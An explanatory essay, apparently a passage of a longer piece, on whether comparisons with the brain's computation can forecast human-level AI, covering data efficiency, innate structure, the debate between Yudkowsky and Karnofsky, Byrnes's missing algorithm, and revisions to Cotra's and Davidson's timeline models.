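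These experiments show that machines can learn from less data by using more compute. They don't show that brains do the same, and the methods so far save little data for the compute they add. If a brain used 1,700 times as much computation per word as a large model, it would still be saving far more data with that extra computation than these methods do.

### Do children have better data?

Children see, touch and hear the things that people around them talk about, and Frank suggests that this could help them learn what words mean. Counting the raw bits from their senses would reverse the data gap. Christiano estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2e8 bits a second, so a five-year-old who has been awake half the time has received about 1.6e16 bits of visual data. At 16 bits per token, 3.6e12 tokens contain about 6e13 bits, almost 300 times fewer. But much of the visual data is repetitive,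 since one moment usually looks like the next.

Hu and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although other research links sight to faster learning. Vision therefore can't be the main reason that 100 million words are enough. Touch, sound and movement might still matter, because blind children have all three.

Adding pictures hasn't helped BabyLM models much either. No entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. The better of the 2025 picture-trained baselines averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, almost the same as the 55.4 averaged by GPT-2 trained on text alone. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for moving around a room and handling what is in it, and Charpentier and colleagues also say that the image features they supplied may have held the models back. These results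 are therefore weak evidence against the importance of sensory experience, much weaker than the evidence from blind children against the importance of sight.

Children's language also comes from people who respond to them. Adults often simplify their speech, and a child who points and asks "what's that?" chooses the next example. Simplified speech alone seems to help models little. In the results that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia, though in another study GPT-2 models did better with a child-oriented collection. Children may not need much speech directed at them, since Tsimane children, who grow up in a forager-farmer population, hear very little.

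Researchers have also tried choosing the order of the examples. Arranging text by hand from simple to complex hasn't reliably improved scores. Methods that adapt to which examples are difficult for the model work better. The 2025 language-task winner in the 10-million-word track used one that concentrated on words the model could not yet predict easily.

BabyLM's interaction track came closer to a conversation. In the winning method, a small model wrote endings to stories, and a larger Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the interactive baseline and 63.0 for the best text-only baseline. Choshen and colleagues report that no interactive entry beat the entries in the 100-million-word text track. These results leave active choice of data largely untested, because story scores are only one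 kind of feedback and don't let the learner decide what to find out.

### Innate structure and the genome

Evolution may also have given babies a head start. According to Frank, some researchers think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, people and events, while others think the brain's structure lets it acquire such knowledge quickly.

The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6e9 bits, and the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so there is at most one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can't specify the strength of each synapse separately, so a baby can't inherit those strengths the way a copy of a trained model inherits its weights. The genome could contain shorter instructions, such as which regions connect, which experiences count as rewards, and how synapses change.

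Such instructions could still contain a lot of useful information. At about six characters a word, 100 million words make 600 megabytes of plain text, slightly less than the whole genome. The genome also carries instructions for the rest of the body, so only part of it is available for the brain. What is inherited could still matter as much as years of conversation, but the genome is too small to hold a training set of trillions of words.

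The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because the sentences they hear are consistent with many different grammars, yet they reliably settle on the right one. Large language models seem to count against this, since they learn grammar without such constraints, and some researchers say that they refute it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models reach high scores consistently only with far more text than any child gets, and that models given realistic amounts fail on the constructions that Chomsky's argument depends on.

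The small models' failure to learn the difficult constructions doesn't establish that Chomsky was right, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed with the same words. The models also used little compute, which makes their failure even less decisive. To support innate structure more directly, researchers would need to build a suspected constraint into a model and show that it then learned those constructions from as much language as a child gets.

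### Better ways to learn from the same text

Changes to the model and its training task have produced some of the clearest gains in BabyLM. GPT-2 learns only to predict the next token. GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides, so it can learn from the same sentence in more than one way. When the organisers trained both on the same 100 million words for ten passes, GPT-BERT's best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks and GPT-2 scored 55.4. The two models also differ in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training task.

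Bazin and colleagues argue that if language models learned as children do, replacing encyclopedia articles with realistic speech should make a clearer difference. Because it often doesn't, they suggest that either children and models generalise differently or children use something in speech that the models miss, such as whether a parent is talking.

Both possibilities suggest that the difference lies more in the learner than in the words, but neither explains what the learner does differently. Better weight decay and ensembles made training several times more data-efficient without any new principle of learning. Whether researchers will find a learning rule that closes the remaining gap of orders of magnitude is a separate question about algorithms.

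### Is training more like evolution?

All these comparisons liken a model's training to a person's childhood. A trained model can also learn from its prompt, the text a user gives it. After seeing a few examples of an unfamiliar task, it can often do the task without any change to its weights. When it learns this way, a model may need no more examples than a person does.

On this view, training resembles evolution. It produces a system that can learn quickly from its prompt, much as an individual learns from experience. The large number of training tokens would not be evidence that the finished model learns slowly, just as the length of evolution isn't evidence that children learn slowly. The appropriate comparison for training compute would also be closer to the evolution anchor, which is far larger than the lifetime anchor.

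The amount of text that models need before they can learn from a prompt fits the analogy. Frank wrote in 2023 that this ability seemed to appear only after very large amounts of training, and that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters lacked it. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM entries through prompts and concluded that their training text was too limited for the ability to become reliable. They cite earlier work showing that the parts of a network that find and continue patterns in a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 25 to 50 times what the contest allows, but far less than the trillions used to train large models.

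Training is only partly analogous to evolution, because it also teaches a model facts that the genome doesn't encode, such as the capital of France. A model with 1e12 parameters could hold about 250 gigabytes at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, over 300 times the size of the genome, and much of that is facts people learn during their lives. Training therefore provides some of what people get from evolution and much of what they learn at school. Counting all of training as evolution would overstate how fast the model learns.

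It is also hard to tell whether a prompt has taught a model something or helped it use what it already knew. A few examples of translation into French may only show the model which task to do. Tests with invented words, rules or games make it less likely that the model is relying on earlier knowledge, though it may still have seen something similar in the trillions of words it was trained on. Children do something similar when they learn a new board game at school, and Frank points out that even those who have heard relatively little language can learn one.

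Learning from a prompt adds little to inference compute. A model with 1e12 active parameters would use about 2e17 FLOP to read a manual of 100,000 tokens, plus some extra to relate distant parts of the text. A person reading 100,000 words at 250 words a minute would take nearly seven hours, and a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 2.4e19 FLOP in that time. If the model learned as much from the manual as the person did, it would do so with about a hundredth of the compute.

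A person also keeps what they learn and builds on it for years. A model whose weights stay fixed loses the contents of its prompt when the session ends and has to read them again to use them. If developers could make learning from a prompt last and accumulate, they would need to train the model on the trillions of tokens only once, and it might then learn a new skill from only as much experience as a person needs.

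## Once hardware matches the brain, is the algorithm the bottleneck?

The largest training runs already use more computation than one brain is thought to perform by adulthood, and a better learning method might let machines do more with that computation. Some researchers expect such a method soon after the hardware is available, because powerful hardware makes the search easier. Others think finding the method is the hard part, and that nobody can predict its discovery date by comparing chips with brains.

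### Engines and aeroplanes

Hans Moravec believed that computer power determines how fast AI research progresses. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs 1e13 operations a second, and he expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument with a higher estimate, 2e16 operations a second, and asked when a $1,000 computer would reach it.

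Forecasts of this kind can tolerate large errors in the estimate for the brain, as long as hardware keeps improving exponentially. If the compute a buyer can afford doubles every D years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of F moves the date by

D × log₂(F) years

If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the estimate shifts the predicted date by only ten years. The top and bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain are about 13 doublings apart, or 13 years, so someone who holds this view has little need to settle how much computing dendrites do. But the formula covers only hardware, so they must also defend the assumption that somebody will have the right software by then.

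The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defends it with an analogy to early flight. In the late 1800s, an optimist could have said that someone would build a flying machine within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic could have answered that birds flap their wings, that nobody knew how they soared or steered, and that evolution had taken a very long time to produce them. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect the power and weight of engines from the period. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle, with the motor on the Wright brothers' Flyer close to that level. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade in which powered flight arrived depended on engines, although insight and experiment determined who flew first.

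Kokotajlo claims that more engine power increases the number of aircraft designs that would work, so people find one sooner. In the same way, a larger network with more training might succeed with a cruder learning method. But some insight is still necessary. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with a hundred times the power. Kokotajlo's own example was a simple, overpowered craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it stable, and he later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't make an aircraft stable.

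He also thinks the brain's complexity doesn't show that a simple design couldn't work, because evolution would have produced complicated brains either way. Even if a very simple network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a person does, evolution would probably not have produced it, because it would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder. Evolution would have favoured intricate ways of getting the same abilities from a smaller brain. Machines may not need everything brains have, just as aeroplanes never needed to be as energy-efficient as birds. A sceptic who points to something brains do and machines don't, such as learning from few examples, therefore has to show that an AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough compute.

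Flight is only one case, and a reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested fusion as a counterexample. The Sun fuses hydrogen with a very simple design, and physicists know that temperature and pressure are the key variables, but controlling the hot gas has still been difficult. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a survey of other inventions that had a natural model.

### Can a brain's compute date an invention?

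Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that hardware forecasts leave out most of what determines the date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he lists three things it depends on. They are the compute available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a group with that knowledge would need. If C(t) is the compute available in year t, K(t) is the state of knowledge, and R is the compute required at that state, then human-level AI becomes possible when

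C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec could graph the available compute, C. For the compute required, he used a constant, the brain's operations per second. But the requirement falls as people learn more, and nobody has a graph of it. Suppose available compute rises tenfold every four years while the requirement falls tenfold over the same period. If the requirement starts at 100 times the available compute, the two meet in four years. If it starts at a trillion times, they meet in 24. We can't find the starting requirement by measuring a brain, because it depends on what researchers know.

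Yudkowsky also argues that if matching the brain's compute could predict when human-level AI will arrive, matching its use of any other resource should work too. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks human-level AI should have arrived when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer. People see the mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He thinks brains and machines use computation just as differently, and that comparing their compute only seems reasonable because we know so little about how either would use computation to produce intelligence.

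A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises something at a glance, the brain has time for perhaps 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by using a huge number of neurons at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, and it can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn. Parallel hardware often can't imitate sequential work, because later steps need the results of earlier ones. Yudkowsky imagines building a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processors, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently take that much computing. He is therefore confident that someone who knew how could build a human-level mind with fewer FLOP/s than a brain uses.

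This is a good argument that the brain's figure is not a minimum, but it doesn't give a date either. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report had never assumed the equivalence Yudkowsky attacked. Cotra estimated the compute needed for one expensive route, training a very large network with methods like those of 2020. If that route would work, by the time someone can afford it, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky calls the result a soft upper bound. In the notation above, he claims only that R is probably no larger than some amount B, so the AI should arrive by about the time C reaches B.

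Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper bound holds only if the route works, and he doubted it would. He suspected that a network with exactly GPT's design, scaled up to human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design, with decades of refinement, probably would work. Their disagreement was therefore mainly about neural networks, and better measurements of the brain would not have settled it.

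Karnofsky's answer to the 20-watt example is also about neural networks. He would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and no better measure were available. He thinks compute comes much closer to meeting these conditions. That seems right about training compute, but it means the case for using compute comes from the record of artificial networks, and the brain provides only a rough sense of scale.

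Readers of the exchange also disagreed about whether research resembles evolution closely enough that we can learn about one from the other. One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people use insight, so their path to a working mind may have nothing in common with evolution's. Another replied that researchers study and borrow from what evolution produced, so the two paths are related even if the search processes aren't. Borrowing makes the brain more useful as a source of designs, but we still can't infer from that how long the borrowing will take.

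### An algorithm nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can too. He thinks the algorithm has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered, and that developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

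His evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random settings. The design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet the same design produced farming, science and space rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, a program based on it should be able to do what the cortex does, but the programs written so far do far less.

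Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could train this algorithm from scratch as well as run it. That is a bold claim even on low estimates of the brain's compute, because such a card, at 8.3e13 FLOP/s, would need nearly four years to perform 1e22 FLOP, the lifetime total for a brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He also guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of further research would take it well past human ability. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes continued work on language models.

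An idea can be simple once people know it and still take decades to find, so the algorithm could be simple even though nobody has found it with so much money at stake. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he gives wheels on suitcases as an example. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. Nobody has solved it, but that doesn't show that the proof must be long.

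A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raises stronger objections, pointing out that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain much of how to build one, yet it took many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. The commenter adds that developers could probably combine a brain-like method with language models or with imitation of people, in which case its abilities would arrive more gradually than Byrnes expects. These objections weaken his estimate of 30 person-years more than his claim that the algorithm exists.

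In another discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV and Mamba, match it but don't substantially exceed it. If very different designs perform about equally well, scale may matter more than design. Another reader replied that the alternatives may share a limit because they share an overall approach. They all learn mainly by predicting text, so their similar performance is little evidence about how well a system that learns in some other way would do.

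A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, questioned whether the algorithm machines are missing is in the cortex. On this view, the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and machines lack an equivalent of the brain's other parts. The missing invention would then be an addition to a language model, and it might need as much compute as language models do.

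### Which came first in practice?

Some abilities have appeared soon after the compute for them became affordable, whatever design people used, as we would expect if hardware were the bottleneck. Others have appeared only once someone found the right algorithm for hardware that was already powerful enough, which suggests that algorithms can be the bottleneck too.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how much hardware was available before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text existed in digital form. Even at a modest 1e12 FLOP/s each, one year's chips could in principle have done all the arithmetic in GPT-3's training in less than an hour. Training also needs fast connections between chips, so nobody could have trained GPT-3 that quickly, but a worldwide shortage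 of arithmetic capacity had not held language models back.

Other ideas came years before the hardware they needed. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander dates multi-layer networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. The basic design existed for 43 years before it became the main route to better AI. Likely reasons include a lack of compute, data and good training tricks. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and says developers spent most of that time scaling up.

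The transformer shows how closely algorithms and hardware depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage in compute efficiency over the older LSTM was modest at small scale but about 350-fold at the scale of 2023's models. Someone who invented it in the 1990s might therefore have found it only modestly useful. But the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 350-fold increase takes 3.6 years. By this measure, an industry that never found the transformer would have been less than four years behind if it could keep paying for the growth, though 350 times the compute would also have cost about 350 times as much.

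The switch to reasoning models around 2024 looks smaller. One estimate equates it to a tenfold increase in training compute, which would have saved about 1.4 years of growth. It also probably depended on earlier scaling. Developers train these models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it has to generate about a million answers to get one success to learn from. Raising the success rate to one in a hundred cuts that to about a hundred answers. Larger ordinary training runs raised the success rate enough to make this kind of training practical.

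Alexander draws a similar conclusion in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He finds only two sudden changes in the trends, when training runs began to grow faster around 2010 and when reasoning arrived in 2024. He doesn't count reasoning as the kind of invention Yudkowsky had in mind, one that would make earlier measurements of progress useless. In the figures he cites, the compute used for training grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms tripled what each unit of compute could achieve each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 54% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms supplied 46%.

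Yudkowsky doubted that GPT's design could go much beyond GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond it, but developers also changed how they train them, most obviously by adding reasoning. His prediction looks wrong about what companies could achieve by adjusting the design, though it remains untested for the unmodified design.

Kokotajlo's analogy has also had a mixed result. The milestone he proposed was a network as large as the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Companies passed it years ago in total training compute without producing a machine that can do everything people do. They may not have reached it in size, because a model with 1e12 parameters has only a hundredth as many parameters as a brain has synapses, even on the lower count of 1e14. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure size and training time, so it is hard to say whether the prediction has failed.

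This record favours a mixture of the two views for the kind of AI companies have been building. It can't rule out Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, because an invention nobody has made doesn't appear in any trend. Likewise, a graph of progress in 1930 would not have shown how much energy a nuclear chain reaction could release.

### How long until the next big invention?

Suppose Byrnes is right that language models aren't enough. Alexander replies that this is no reason to assume the replacement is far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) he recommends it for cases where people don't understand the underlying process. If it applies to the time between inventions, and the last one came a years ago, then the chance of waiting more than another r years is

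a / (a + r)

When a and r are equal, the chance is one half. Alexander gives the first two waiting times for each row below, and the formula gives the third.

| An invention as important as | Years since it | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

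Alexander emphasises the left side of the table, which implies that even if AI needs an advance as large as deep learning, that advance has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. The right side, calculated with the same formula, gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 48 years. He expects the real wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will soon add to it. The estimate also depends on which past invention the missing one resembles, and none of the rows applies if the brain's algorithm is unlike anything on his list.

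He also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume where it left off. A new method also wouldn't need another five years of scaling, because the data centres already exist.

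Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who want systems that can learn from little experience. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and still makes strange mistakes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent decades promoting designs loosely inspired by the brain that might do better.

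Byrnes's essay implies a different course of events from Alexander's. If the new method's performance scales differently with compute, there is no reason to expect it to start at the level where language models stop. It could look useless for years and then overtake them with a tiny fraction of their compute. Byrnes has also argued that a system trained to imitate cannot become one that keeps learning from its own experience. If so, language models might keep improving at many tasks without ever acquiring this ability, just as each new version of Stockfish plays better chess but still does nothing else. The stall in scaling that Alexander proposes as the trigger might then never occur, and companies would have less reason to look for another method.

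A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a commercial reason why models don't keep learning after release. Companies replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with the next version. On this account, companies haven't built the ability because it hasn't been worth building, and they would have more reason to build it if new models came out less often.

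### Experiments take compute

AI researchers usually find new algorithms by experiment. They train one model with a proposed change and another without it, then compare the two. More compute lets them try more changes or test each one at a larger scale, so the amount of hardware affects how fast algorithms improve.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used this to explain why a breakthrough might be more likely now than in the past. Another commenter saw no reason to expect one within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. The first commenter replied that researchers could not previously afford experiments on the scale of a human life. This commenter took a lifetime to be about 3e23 FLOP and put the price of a run that size at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. At the price Cotra used for 2020, the same run would have cost $3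 million. A laboratory with $100 million could afford 33 such runs at the 2020 price, 500 at $200,000 each and more than 3,000 at $30,000 each. The commenter thought this alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in the following ten years above about 25%.

Small experiments take much less compute, but they can mislead researchers. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a fraction of its advantage at larger scales, and might have preferred a trick that helped only small models. If the benefit of future improvements also grows with scale, researchers need large computers to recognise which ideas are good.

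Byrnes expects the opposite. He says researchers who play with toy models and publish the results will lead the way to human-level AI. If his algorithm can learn as well as a person on one graphics card, its advantage should be visible on cheap hardware, and these researchers should already have enough compute. The two positions therefore differ on how large an experiment has to be before a better algorithm gives better results.

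The size of experiments matters even more if AI systems take over the research. A company with machines that perform 3e22 FLOP/s could train the large brain-sized model from earlier in four months. If it used half of that compute to run AI researchers at 1e15 FLOP/s each and the other half for their experiments, it would have 15 million researchers, each with 1e15 FLOP/s for experiments. An experiment of 1e24 FLOP would take a researcher 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, so nearly all of them would have to work on someone else's experiment or do without one. An experiment of 1e18 FLOP, about the size of a BabyLM training run, would take less than 17 minutes.

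In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is low, extra research labour soon becomes useless without extra compute. When it is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking better, for example by choosing more informative experiments or predicting a large run's result from several small ones. The table shows how research output changes in three simple cases when labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same. Output starts at 1 in each case.

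| How labour and compute combine | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Each project needs a fixed amount of both | 1 |
| Output is the square root of labour × compute | 10 |
| Output is the average of labour and compute | 50.5 |

The top row describes research in which every idea needs a large training run, and the bottom row describes research that people could do almost entirely by thinking. Real research is presumably somewhere between them, but it is hard to tell where from the past decade, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew very quickly. A period in which only one of them grew would be much more informative. The elasticity may also change as researchers are added. A hundred extra researchers could probably find ways to use less compute, but ten million would probably have used up those ways already.

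Hardware depends on research in turn. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, at a talk around 2004, why he expected computers to keep improving at the same rate for decades after they matched people. Yudkowsky argued that machines that thought thousands of times faster than their designers should also be able to design better chips much faster. Kurzweil answered that research by AI was exactly what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since human thought had produced the trend and there was no reason for it to hold once something faster did the thinking. The same objection applies to forecasts based on past algorithmic progress, because a steady trend in human research may not continue when machines do the research. A shortage of compute or the time it takes to build factories could still hold the machines back.

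### If spending on compute stops growing

A halt in spending would distinguish between the two views better than the past decade has. Cheaper chips would still add some compute each year, but the figures below are based on constant compute.

At the growth rates Alexander cites, compute and algorithms together improve 10.7-fold a year, so a thousandfold gain takes about 2.9 years. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same gain would take 6.3 years, more than twice as long. If better algorithms mostly depend on ever larger experiments, their progress would slow as well. At 1.7-fold a year, for instance, the gain would take 13 years. Someone who agrees with Moravec that computer power sets the pace should expect it to take around 13 years or longer.

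Kokotajlo's version allows for a gentler slowdown. More computing power makes a working design easier to find, so if compute stopped growing, the problem would stop getting easier but would still be much easier than in 2020. Researchers could keep searching with machines that can perform many lifetimes' worth of computation. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the compute required would keep falling as people learned more and might at any time drop below what was already available, though he gives no way to predict when.

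Alexander's expectation of a quick recovery fits this case less well than the one he has in mind, in which larger models stop getting better but companies still have money and compute. In that case, a new method lets the old growth continue. If the money runs out instead, a new method could make better use of existing data centres, but it couldn't restart the growth in compute by itself. Whether investors returned would depend on how good the method looked at the scale companies could still afford.

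If Byrnes is right, a halt in compute growth would have the smallest effect. Researchers who work on toy models don't need a growing supply of data centres, and a halt might even lead more researchers to look for alternatives to language models. He expects that once someone finds the algorithm, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train it. It would be strong evidence for his view if a small team built a system that learned new skills as quickly as a person while the largest companies' compute stayed flat. If several years of flat spending brought only small gains in efficiency, most of them at laboratories with the biggest machines, that would count in favour of Moravec, though Byrnes could still argue that nobody had found the right idea yet.

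## Which quantity do timeline forecasts need?

People who ask when human-level AI will arrive usually mean when someone could train it. They may also want to know how many copies could run and how much each would cost, or whether one could run on a small machine. The answer to each question depends on a different amount of compute.

### Matching questions to quantities

| Question | Quantity that answers it |
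|---|---|
| When could someone train such a system? | Training compute with the algorithms of that year |
| How many could run at once, and at what price? | Inference compute |
| Could one ever run on a small machine? | Minimum compute, for a stated amount of memory |

To predict the date of the first training run, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute the run would take and when a developer could afford it. The brain's FLOP/s can help with the compute estimate, but only with further assumptions about how much experience the system needs. The result is only the date when training becomes affordable. Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare Cotra's inputs with other forecasters', describes Cotra's model as giving the probability that the necessary compute would be attainable in a given year, and a developer would still have to carry out the training successfully.

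The proven lower bounds for the small machine are far too low to rule out even a cheap computer. Whether a cheap computer would be enough matters for regulation. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) argued that governments could slow AI by controlling chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Such controls would work only while AI needs a lot of advanced chips, and they would do more to prevent new training runs than to stop people from running a model they already have.

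### Dates based on the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil based their AI timelines on when computers would match the brain's operations per second. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec changed his forecast from 2010 to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s.

The increase in Moravec's estimate for the brain can't explain most of the 30-year revision to his forecast. His later estimate, based on the retina, was ten times his 1988 figure. Computing power grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, which takes less than seven years at one doubling every two years.

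Training also requires a machine faster than the brain. A machine that only matched the brain's rate would take 32 years to perform the computation in Cotra's lifetime anchor. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 100 times that rate, or another 6.6 doublings. The date when hardware matches the brain's rate is therefore too early, even if a machine can learn as efficiently as a child.

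Cotra's 2020 model used the total compute needed for training instead of a rate of computation. Under the model, transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

The most important reason she gave was a lower bar for "transformative", and none of her main reasons was a lower estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. She had been imagining an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of developing AI would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated developers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

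She also thought an AI could do this work without learning new skills as quickly as people do, so training could use shorter horizons. Her original short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds, but she now gave significant weight to one second, roughly the horizon of a language model. Finally, she found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept a compute requirement but let AI speed up its own development. Systems that can do part of the work attract more investment and help with research, so the remaining progress takes less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says his changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.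 John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) gives 2040 for the interactive version of the model.

### Why Cotra's date now looks late

It is too early to judge a median forecast of 2052, but we can check the growth rates behind it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. The forecasts assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, this difference explains about three-quarters of the gap, and faster growth in physical compute explains the rest.

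Cotra had based her figure mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, and nobody could yet do the same for transformative AI. The retrospective argues that she should have chosen a faster one. By 2020, matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve.

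Even without Cotra's adjustment, a 1.7-fold gain would have raised total growth only to about 4.7-fold a year, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this weakness early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later argued that Cotra should have treated the growth rates as uncertain, which would have given more probability to early dates.

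A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, where Scott Alexander published the retrospective, suspected that social pressure had helped to keep Cotra's 2020 forecast respectable. In 2022 Cotra found several ways to shorten her forecast without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's was really the only study of its kind available to her. That is a good defence of her choice of growth rate but doesn't answer the commenter's point that the rest of the model left a lot of room for judgement.

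*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Rough estimates can work well when each input is nearly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of 2, in random directions, the typical error in their product is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If each is off by a factor of 100, the typical error is a factor of about 30,000. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method that produced them is unreliable.

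Alexander noted that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's result. This makes the evolution anchor less of a problem, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right. Critics can't refute that anchor either, because nobody has trained a transformative AI and learned how much compute it takes.

### Two corrections to Davidson's model

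The retrospective also says Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates alone don't produce that date.

| Change to Davidson's model | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's figure of 2030 is an average of several scenarios, which range from 2026 to about 2035. His growth rates also differ slightly from those in the retrospective. He gives about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data and 2.5-fold in the original interactive model.

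The lower requirement is more debatable, as Crox acknowledges. Davidson's model put the requirement at 1e36 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Crox replaced this with an estimate based on existing systems. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development, and estimated that they had taken about 1e27 effective FLOP to train. Davidson had judged that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a factor of about 200,000, which gives a requirement of 2e32 effective FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

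Crox admits that the share of research AI could automate is hard to establish. His evidence includes a METR test in which late-2024 systems scored about as well as human researchers who worked for four hours. But many research projects take months, and a system that does well on a self-contained task may be much less useful on a real project. Crox considers any share from 1% to 10% reasonable.

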